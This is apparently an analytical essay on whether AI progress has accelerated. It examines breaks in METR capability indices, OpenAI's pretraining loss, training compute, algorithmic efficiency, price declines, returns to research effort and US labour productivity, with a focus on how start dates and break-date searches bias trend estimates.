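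In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus models. A bigger model can raise the index once without changing the pace of progress afterwards. If the index kept growing by 15 points a year but also jumped by 9 points halfway through the year after October 2025, a line fitted to that year would have a slope of about 29 points a year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change, could explain the data from public models alone. But he argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule this out, because those models continue the steep trend. Adding recent internal models also raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

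A jump and a faster pace can both be real, though. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio is 1.69 if the faster pace begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to use it. In this refit, about two thirds of the 90% speed-up that METR reports remains, and the jump accounts for most of the rest.

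dprkay warns that the error bars are very large and the pattern could be noise. The internal models also add less information than their number suggests. Two of them have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of one underlying model. Counting both gives that model twice the weight.

Internal models could also bias the slope if they are dated differently from older models. An unreleased model may get the date it was ready for testing, while older models get their public release dates. A model dated three months before its release would then appear nearly 4 points above an unchanged trend of 15 points a year. With internal models only at the recent end of the series, this would look like an acceleration.

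Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR may have better grounds for its conclusion than it could publish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial change in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests the late arrival of large-scale reasoning training as one possibility. The public scores make some acceleration likely, but a ratio of 1.5 fits them about as well as a ratio of 2.

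### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The second case has a much larger ratio. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use this measure to compare progress and set shared safety standards.

A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of 37%,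 40% and 47% for the correct token.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, which cover 13 models scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. The lines fit best when they met in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

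The later line is fitted to few points. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 all came before the hinge, so at most nine of the 13 models came after it. The number of separate pretraining runs is probably smaller, because companies often build several releases on one base model. Andrews's test couldn't reach the 5% level here, whatever the loss values were, because with nine models before the break and four after it, there are only six earlier stretches of four consecutive models to compare with.

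Still, the recent fall is too large to dismiss as noise. The fitted line drops by about 0.12 from the hinge to mid-November 2026, compared with only 0.07 in the more than three years before the hinge. The ratio is doubtful, and so is what it implies about the future.

The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one depends heavily on a single early model, GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than the fitted line falls in the whole period before the hinge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Starting the series at GPT-4 would therefore make the earlier slope close to zero, and the ratio could be almost any large number. If the loss fell by 0.02 between those two models, the later slope of 0.156 a year would be about 21 times the earlier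 one, and if it fell by 0.01, about 43 times. The difference between the slopes, 0.134 a year, is a much more stable summary. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of about four to ten times for the ratio, depending on how it fits the trend.

A frontier series, which keeps only record-setting models, would move part of the 2026 improvement back to early 2025. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026, and most of the models in between were worse. Some of the fall in loss after the hinge in the full series is therefore OpenAI returning to a level it had already reached with a more expensive model.

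The measurement may also have changed. OpenAI switched to a new way of dividing text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not account for this. If the new method cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the figure for an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. This would make the early trend too flat by hiding real progress after GPT-4. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the method changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little test data.

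### Faster research or delayed gains?

One explanation for the steep fall is that OpenAI's research has sped up, perhaps because AI now does much of it. The break would then be a change in slope, and the new pace could continue. That would be remarkable, because standard scaling laws predict that each reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before, so loss should fall more slowly as compute grows at a steady rate.

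gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a duller explanation and calls it the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then came a model with the code name Spud, in about March 2026, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years' worth of ordinary improvements, and used computing power that it had already accumulated for a few larger runs. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which leaves time for another one in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

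If gw is right, the break is closer to a level shift spread over several models, and the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. The average rate over a longer period, including both the stall and the recovery, would then be a better guide to the future. The loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.76 in the second half of 2026, or about 0.04 a year. The table applies three rates to the same forecast, which ends at 0.70, the start of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities.

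| Rate taken from | Fall a year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.04 | 1.5 years |
| Fitted line after February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months |

Anthropic's figures lend some support to gw's account. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. We'd expect this difference if much of OpenAI's high ratio comes from a stalled base period. The two companies used different test data, so the levels and slopes aren't directly comparable.

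But Anthropic's curve doesn't rule out faster research, since its loss also seems to have started improving faster. Both explanations could also be true. OpenAI could have released two years of delayed gains in the same months that AI began to speed up its work, and a handful of recent points in one series isn't enough to show how much each contributed.

### Why didn't the capability indices break too?

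If better prediction makes models more capable, a sevenfold change in loss ought to leave some trace in their scores. Yet neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, has a break around February 2026. (The AECI break is several months earlier and concerns another company.)

METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a short note that METR labels as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and both indices allow this. Training can improve this ability while hardly changing the base model's loss. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from better use of tokens up to 2025 and more from better base models in 2026, overall capability could have kept growing at much the same rate.

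Earlier data fit this well. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's ECI score rose by about 26 points with almost no change in loss. Kaplan also stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that produces reasoning models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and found that, among those with equally good base models, the ECI score rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the progress in open models came from something that loss doesn't measure.

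The missing break is less puzzling if falling loss contributed little to the index's growth to begin with. If it accounted for half of that growth, and its contribution became seven times as large, the index would grow four times as fast, which would be easy to see. But if it accounted for only 5%, as it may have done at OpenAI before 2026, the index would grow just 1.3 times as fast, a change too small to detect reliably in nine months of data. The METR researchers' hypothesis may well be right, but the indices could have stayed on trend even if other kinds of progress didn't slow down.

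### Which new observations would separate the explanations?

OpenAI's next base models are the most useful evidence. If one explanation predicts a fall of 0.156 a year and the other about 0.04, their predictions would be 0.06 apart after six months. That is almost as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so two or three new pretraining runs could do much to show which explanation is right. The internal model that Cotra and Denain left out is a first check, and Mowshowitz notes that it is clearly better than GPT-6.2. But gw's account also allows for a few larger runs in quick succession, so one more good model wouldn't be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

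Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. If the 2026 models lie on the curve for earlier models, OpenAI simply trained larger models. If they lie on a single new curve below it, several improvements probably arrived together. If research has sped up, each new model should fall further below the old curve, and the gap should widen by more each year.

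Answering the measurement questions doesn't require new models. OpenAI could report loss per character of code, which doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens, and rescore all 13 models on a larger sample. It could also state which releases share a base model. If OpenAI and Anthropic scored their models on the same dataset, outsiders could check whether the trends in loss changed at the same time. Delayed gains at OpenAI alone couldn't explain a shared break, though the break wouldn't prove that AI caused the change.

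For Anthropic, the test is how fast scores rise from one Mythos model to the next. If Mythos brought only a one-time jump, growth within the family should return to about 15 points a year, while METR's trend implies about 29. dprkay finds that the smaller Opus models have recently improved even faster, at about 35 points a year. They may be catching up by training on Mythos's outputs, so combining the two families in one series could overstate how fast the frontier is advancing.

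Future models will also provide a better test than the present ones because nobody used them to choose October 2025 or February 2026 as the break date. If METR or anyone else writes down now which models will count, how to date them and which slopes to compare, the ordinary significance thresholds will apply to the new data, with no correction for having searched for a break date.

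## How fast have training compute and the returns to it grown?

AI models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because developers use that power better. A trend in capability therefore combines three quantities. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The *return to compute* is how many points a model gains each time its compute doubles. If compute doubles c times a year, efficiency doubles e times a year, and each doubling of either adds b points, capability rises by

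b(c + e) points a year.

A change in any of the three could cause a break in a capability trend, and analysts disagree about how fast each has grown.

### Training compute

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It covered only well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier of September 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system of October 2017. That is 18.2 doublings in 61 months, so those two endpoints alone give the 3.4-month doubling time.

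A later end date changes the estimated doubling time a lot. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a calculation that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The doubling time from AlexNet to GPT-3 is 4.9 months.

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, compared with OpenAI's 15. The table gives some of their estimates. "Large" models used far more training compute than others of their time, and "regular" models are the rest.

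| Window | Models | Number | Doubling time, months (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | All | 19 | 21.3 (16.2–31.3) |
| 2010–2022 | All | 98 | 5.6 (5.0–6.2) |
| September 2012 – February 2022 | All | 93 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
| September 2012 – December 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) |
| December 2017 – February 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) |
| 2016–2022 | Regular | 60 | 5.9 (4.4–7.9) |
| 2016–2022 | Large | 19 | 10.7 (7.9–25.6) |

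Most of the gap between the doubling times of 3.4 and 6 months comes from ending the window in 2017. Over roughly OpenAI's window, the larger sample gives 3.7 months, so OpenAI's small sample wasn't the main cause. Starting in 2010 rather than 2012 also makes almost no difference.

The doubling time was 3.7 months before December 2017 and 4.5 months after it, but 5.7 months over the whole period. The whole-period figure can be longer than both because the lines fitted to the two subperiods don't meet. The earlier line ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the later one starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop. The earlier line probably ends so high because the AlphaGo systems came near the end of its window, where observations have the most weight. Unjoined lines distorted the estimates of recent warming in the same way. The two slopes differ by less than one standard error, so the series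 for all models gives no real evidence of a slowdown after 2017.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which a separate series of very large models began with AlphaGo in late 2015. Training compute for regular models then kept doubling about every 6 months, while compute for the large ones doubled about every 10 months. The weakness of this account is that they first picked the large models by eye and then chose a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. They acknowledge that other interpretations are possible and that the slower growth may be noise. A series that opens with systems trained on unusually large amounts of compute will also tend to have a shallow slope.

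The 2010 break date has better support than the late-2015 one. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 partly because researchers were already training deep networks on graphics chips by then, a reason independent of the compute figures. They based the late-2015 date on the compute figures themselves.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4-fold to 6-fold. At 5-fold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The next table shows how much the choice of estimate matters over five years.

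| Estimate | Doubling time, months | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 2012 | 3.4 | 200,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models, 2012–2022 | 5.7 | 1,500-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 | 67-fold |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models, from 2020 | 5.2 | 3,000-fold |

Extrapolating OpenAI's trend in 2018 would have greatly overestimated growth, while extrapolating the large-model trend in 2022 would have greatly underestimated it.

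Growth in training compute could also have slowed recently without the slowdown showing in Epoch AI's estimate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while if developers train for longer or use a larger share of their chips for one run. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. If training time had stayed constant, growth of 5-fold a year would have been about 3.6-fold.

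Suppose the growth of training compute had fallen from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year in May 2025. A line fitted from the start of 2020 to November 2026 would still show growth of 4.6-fold a year, by the formula for a slope change inside a window. That is well inside the published range.

### How much does each doubling add?

Even a perfect measurement of compute wouldn't show how much of the progress came from it. Epoch AI reports that the frontier of its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. If compute grew 5-fold a year, it doubled about 2.3 times a year, but many combinations of points gained per doubling and points gained from other sources would add up to 14 a year.

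| Points per doubling | Points a year from compute | Points a year from efficiency | Implied yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 9.4 | 26-fold |
| 2.85 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 6-fold |
| 4 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 2.3-fold |
| 6 | 13.9 | 0.1 | almost none |

If compute grew at a perfectly steady rate, the frontier's history would fit all four rows equally well. Its growth varies slightly, but this helps only a little in telling the rows apart. When the correlation between log compute and the date is 0.95, the standard error of the estimated return to compute is 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and at a correlation of 0.99 it is 7 times that baseline.

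One solution is to compare models of different sizes that came out at about the same time. But the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, in which case the comparison would overstate the gains from compute. The other solution is to run controlled experiments.

Ho and colleagues used their benchmark scores to estimate how much progress came from compute and how much from software, and found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Combining this with Epoch AI's figures for compute and capability gives the second row. The three figures cover different periods, so the 2.85 points per doubling is only a rough guide.

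### Algorithmic efficiency

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the trend in efficiency from the results of about 230 published language models. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction in total. The paper attributed about a fifth of this, on a log scale, to the *transformer*, the network design nearly all language models now use. It found no clear slowdown after the transformer appeared in 2017.

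Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for those savings by experiment. They removed one innovation at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings gave a 21.7-fold efficiency gain for a modern transformer over an LSTM, the main earlier design, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

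Most of the missing savings seem to come from larger scales. The LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases, so the transformer's advantage grows. In the experiments it went from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the two curves to the training budgets of 2023 and got the following savings:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
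- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

Together these give about 3,360-fold, much closer to 22,000 than the small experiments had suggested. But the largest transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the 352 figure depends on a very long extrapolation. A small error in either curve's slope would change that figure a lot.

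Gundlach and colleagues compare their rate of 2.1-fold a year with the earlier paper's 2.8-fold, but the totals behind these rates imply different spans of time. A 22,000-fold saving at 2.8-fold a year takes just under ten years, while a 3,360-fold saving at 2.1-fold a year takes about eleven. Over eleven years, the 22,000-fold saving would average 2.5-fold a year.

The starting algorithm affects the trend estimate even more than the span does. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers with a *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. As developers train these models with more compute, their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Efficiency therefore doesn't grow at all when the ordinary transformer is the starting point.

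The 63% also depends on how fast compute grows, which Gundlach and colleagues take to be 4.1-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage over an LSTM by about 2.2. If training budgets stopped growing, the 63% would fall to zero even though no algorithms had changed. An analyst could then find a clear break in the efficiency series that was caused by the halt in compute growth.

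The sixfold yearly saving estimated by Ho and colleagues is not evidence that efficiency has started to improve faster, because it is based on benchmark capability instead of loss. It can therefore include gains from reasoning training, which the two older estimates leave out.

### The price of a given performance

The price users pay for a given level of model performance depends on efficiency, but also on chip costs and the seller's profit margin.

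In 2025 Epoch AI found that this price was falling by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls had come in the latest year, so a sample starting in 2024 gave faster estimated declines than one that included earlier years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used a similar approach and found a much slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

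By September 2026 the main estimate had settled between these figures. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They apply this rate to the past five years, but their benchmark data cover only about three, and the evidence for earlier years is coarser.

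The price of reaching a given score falls more slowly the longer ago a model first reached it. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily on a log scale between those points, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. An analyst who starts the series a year late would therefore report a much slower decline for the same score.

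This could explain much of the difference between the estimates. A sample that starts in 2024 contains many scores that models had only just reached, and prices fall fastest for those. A later start date would then give a higher estimate even if every performance level got cheaper on the same schedule.

The same problem affects tests for a break in prices. Du (2026) reports a Chow test that identifies May 2024 as the turning point for token prices. If that date came from searching the price data, the ordinary Chow threshold is too low. A significant break might also only reflect a change in which models were on sale.

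A price index of the whole market falls far more slowly than the price of the cheapest option. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how list prices vary with capability across models, and how that relationship shifted from January 2025 to July 2026. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% range roughly 10% to 59%), whereas a 13-fold annual fall is a drop of 92% a year.

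Zhu's series also moves in steps. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the total change because important new models came out then. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, though its uncertainty range allows for a modest fall or rise. A window that starts in 2026 would suggest that progress on price had stopped, but this may only be a pause before the next group of cheap models comes out.

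### Returns to research effort

The hardest quantity to estimate is how much efficiency improves when developers put more into research. Forecasters want to know this because AI may soon do much of the research itself. A common way to model it is

growth rate of A = k R^λ A^(−β),

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and k is a constant. A larger λ means that extra effort helps more, and a larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. The return to research effort is r = λ/β. If effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles at r times that rate.

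If AI does the research, so that effort grows in proportion to efficiency, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up by itself if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, both in logarithms, so it has the problems of both trend estimates. The table uses the efficiency estimates above and two illustrative growth rates for effort. Effort might double each year if measured by the number of researchers, or grow 5-fold each year if measured by computing power for experiments, assuming that power grows as fast as training compute.

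| Yearly efficiency gain | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort grows 5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 2.8-fold | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The results lie on both sides of 1, so they can't show whether automated research would speed up or slow down.

A regression on the full history doesn't solve this, because effort and efficiency have both risen fairly steadily. For example, λ = 0.3 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.9 with β = 0.6 both give r = 1.5, and steady growth in effort eventually produces the same growth in efficiency in both cases. The two cases differ only when effort departs from its trend. If effort suddenly doubled, the growth rate of efficiency would immediately rise by 23% in the first case and by 87% in the second.

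The simple ratio is also valid only if efficiency growth has already reached its long-run rate, which can take years. If efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, half of any initial gap from that rate remains after about 3.3 years when β is 0.2 and 1.1 years when β is 0.6. With five or ten years of data, an analyst can easily mistake this adjustment for a high or low return to research.

### Which checks remain usable?

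Training compute is the series best suited to the methods in the earlier sections, because its record contains dozens of models. An analyst can repeat the estimate from every start year and search for a break with a test that accounts for the search and for autocorrelation. But the analyst has to decide first which models to include, and should apply the same rule in every period. The analyst should also show both trend lines that meet at the break and trend lines that don't, since a large difference between them is a warning that the mix of models has changed.

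Changing the reference algorithm is a more useful check on efficiency trends than changing the start date. Measuring the saving at a fixed amount of compute also helps, because it prevents growth in training budgets from creating a trend. The fairest way to compare price trends is to measure how fast prices fell for different levels of performance over the same length of time after each level was first reached. If prices fell faster in the first year after a 2025 milestone than in the first year after a 2023 milestone, that would be evidence of a real speed-up.

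Break tests are of little help in estimating the returns to research effort, because a break in efficiency could come from a change in effort, λ or β. Dropping some years and re-estimating r can show that the estimate is fragile, but a stable estimate may only mean that effort and efficiency both kept growing steadily. A sudden change in effort for an outside reason, such as a chip shortage that cut one laboratory's experiments but not another's, would be more informative than several more years of steady growth.

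## Has AI raised the growth rate of labour productivity?

AI has probably raised US labour productivity so far, but too little to show clearly in the national figures. Output per hour worked has grown faster since the pandemic than in the 2010s, and some economists see this as an early effect of AI. The size of the speed-up depends on the start date, and part of it seems to have begun before companies had *generative AI*, which produces text, images and code.

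### How long did the 1990s speed-up take to recognise?

The closest precedent is the spread of computers and the internet. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* puts productivity growth outside farming at 2.9% a year from 1947 to 1972, 1.5% from 1973 to 1996, and 2.9% over the next ten years. The change in the 1990s looks obvious now, but economists were still arguing about it in 2000. Some thought about half of the improvement came from the business cycle and much of the rest hadn't spread beyond the computer industry.

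Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, searched for breaks of unknown date in the productivity of factories that make durable goods, such as cars and machinery. The data are monthly growth rates from March 1947 to April 2001 (Quantargo, *US Labor Productivity*). The clearest break came between 1992 and 1996, which left more than four years of later data. With the usual 15% trimming, a search of a series that starts in 1947 can't include a break at the start of 1996 until the data reach the second half of 2004. With 5% trimming, the data need to reach only mid-1998.

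James Kahn and Robert Rich built a model to recognise such changes sooner. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, combine output per hour with two other series that should grow at the same rate in the long run, hourly pay and consumer spending per hour worked, both adjusted for inflation. They add hours worked to help identify the business cycle. The model splits each series into three parts:

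Qᵢₜ = γᵢXₜ + λᵢxₜ + zᵢₜ

Here X is the shared trend, x is the shared business cycle, and z is noise specific to series i. The coefficients γ and λ measure how strongly the series moves with the trend and the cycle. The trend grows at one of two rates, which Kahn and Rich estimated at 2.9% and 1.3% a year, and it can switch between them in any quarter. The model outputs the probability that the economy is in the high-growth state.

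A switch would show up very slowly in productivity figures alone. Quarterly growth, expressed as an annual rate, had a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points over the postwar period. With that much noise, a quarter of 2.9% growth is only 8% more likely in the high-growth state than in the low-growth one. Raising the probability of high growth from 10% to 90% would take 55 such quarters, or almost 14 years. Consistent with this, Kahn and Rich found in an early version of their work that productivity data alone give too little evidence of a change.

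With all four series, the model would have detected the speed-up much sooner. Kahn and Rich reran it on the data available each August. The estimated probability of high growth rose distinctly in the August 1998 data, and by August 1999 the estimates almost matched those made with hindsight. The model now dates the speed-up to early 1997, so it would have given a clear signal after about a year and a half and a nearly settled estimate after two and a half years.

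The next turning point was harder to detect. From mid-2005, weak pay growth led the model to signal a return to slow productivity growth. The government then revised the pay figures upwards, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich concluded that the trend was still strong. *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) later dated the slowdown to 2004, which meant that the model's first signal had been right and the better data had temporarily hidden the slowdown.

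### How fast has productivity grown since the pandemic?

The first table gives published growth rates for US labour productivity. The rates for 2013–2019 and since 2022 come from Philip Luck's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The rate since early 2023 comes from Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. The others come from the September and December editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the official quarterly release.

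| Window | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| 2013–2019 | 1.3 |
| Late 2007 – late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 – mid-2026 | 2.1 |
| Late 2019 – third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Since 2022 | 2.4 |
| Early 2023 – third quarter of 2025 | 2.7 |

These windows end at different times, which makes them hard to compare. In the next table, every window ends in the third quarter of 2025, and all the figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity, output, and hours worked indexes, nonfarm business*.

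| Start of window | Situation | Growth from endpoints, % a year | Growth from fitted line, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | Last quarter before the pandemic | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Third quarter of 2020 | Many people still out of work | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | Pandemic-era peak | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Second quarter of 2022 | Low point after that peak | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | ChatGPT's release | 2.6 | 2.4 |

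The pandemic causes most of these differences. Between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, output fell by 11% but hours worked fell by 15%, so output per hour rose by 4%. Many of the lost jobs were in restaurants, hotels and shops, where output per hour is low, so losing them raised the average. Productivity stayed high until late 2021, then fell by 2% in six months.

A window that starts in late 2019 has this temporary bulge near its beginning, which flattens a fitted line but doesn't affect the endpoint rate. Starting in mid-2022, at a low point, makes recent growth look faster. ChatGPT's release is easier to justify as a start date than a low point in the data, but it came only two quarters after that low point.

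The choice of base period matters just as much. From early 2017 to late 2019, productivity grew by 2.0% a year, the same as its endpoint rate from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2025. The recent rate is therefore a large acceleration relative to 2013–2019, but not relative to the last three years before the pandemic. Three years are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that the slow growth of the 2010s may have ended before the pandemic. In the Cleveland Fed's version of the Kahn–Rich model, the pandemic-era surge also begins in 2019.

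Productivity typically falls in recessions and rises sharply as a recovery begins, so the Bureau compares whole business cycles. The last complete cycle ran from late 2007 to late 2019. This method works best when both ends of a window are at the same stage of the cycle, and a window that starts in late 2019 may not meet that condition because the current cycle isn't over.

Revisions can change growth estimates long after a quarter has ended. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8%, but by September its estimate was 1.6%. For the third quarter of 2026, the estimate rose from 3.6% in November to 4.9% in December. The index for the third quarter of 2025 was 117.96 in the figures behind the table above and 118.88 in the August 2026 figures of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector*. That revision raises estimated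 growth since ChatGPT's release from 2.6% to 2.9% a year, almost entirely because the estimate of hours worked was lowered.

### Has anyone tested for a break?

Nobody seems to have published a formal break test of US labour productivity on data through 2026. The closest substitute is the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), which uses a model that switches between high and low growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% probability of high growth when applied to labour productivity, but only 21% when applied to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain.

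The San Francisco Fed reran the model with data only up to 1997 to see what it would have shown at the time. Both probabilities were rising then too, and labour productivity gave the stronger signal, but neither was conclusive. The San Francisco Fed takes this as a reason for cautious optimism, but it is a weak one because early signals don't always lead to a boom. The Cleveland Fed notes that the Kahn–Rich model also gave ambiguous readings in the mid-1980s and early 1990s, and several false signals around recessions.

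The Cleveland Fed's own estimate, using data to the third quarter of 2024, was 41%. Three months earlier, the model had still indicated slow growth. The estimate changed because of one new quarter of data and a revision of the data back to 2018. The revision raised productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year, and pay and consumption growth by more. The model's two growth rates are now 1.3% and 3.0%. Actual growth since 2019 has been close to their midpoint, so it isn't surprising that the probabilities don't clearly favour either rate.

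In the figures the Bureau published during 2026, quarterly growth in labour productivity from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026 averaged 2.7% a year, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the 15 quarters are independent, the standard error of the average is about 0.5 points.

The average is then 2.3 standard errors above the 1.5% rate of the previous cycle. With so few observations, the threshold for a 5% test is about 2.1, so the increase would pass if the break date was set in advance as ChatGPT's release and the old rate is known exactly. Without the latest quarter, the figure drops to 2.0 and the test fails. If an analyst had searched for the break date, the threshold would be about 2.9. The increase over the 2.0% growth of 2017–2019, which has its own standard error, is less than one standard error.

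The evidence for a break is suggestive at best, but break tests can easily miss a change of this size. Altansukh and Osborn found no break in non-farm business productivity using data to 2018, even though most economists accept that its growth rate had changed several times.

### How much of the gain do economists credit to AI?

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, is the best-known advocate of the view that AI has raised productivity growth. One argument for this view uses the *productivity J-curve*, which he described with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson in 2021. Companies that adopt a major new technology first spend heavily on training, software and reorganisation. Official statistics count the hours that go into this work but miss much of the value it creates, so measured productivity is too low at first. When the investment pays off, measured productivity rises quickly. In February,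 Fortune (2026) covered the argument that the United States was entering this "harvest phase".

Fortune also quotes Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who notes that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown accepts that earlier job cuts probably reversed overhiring during the pandemic, but argues that continued cuts during a boom imply a large contribution from AI.

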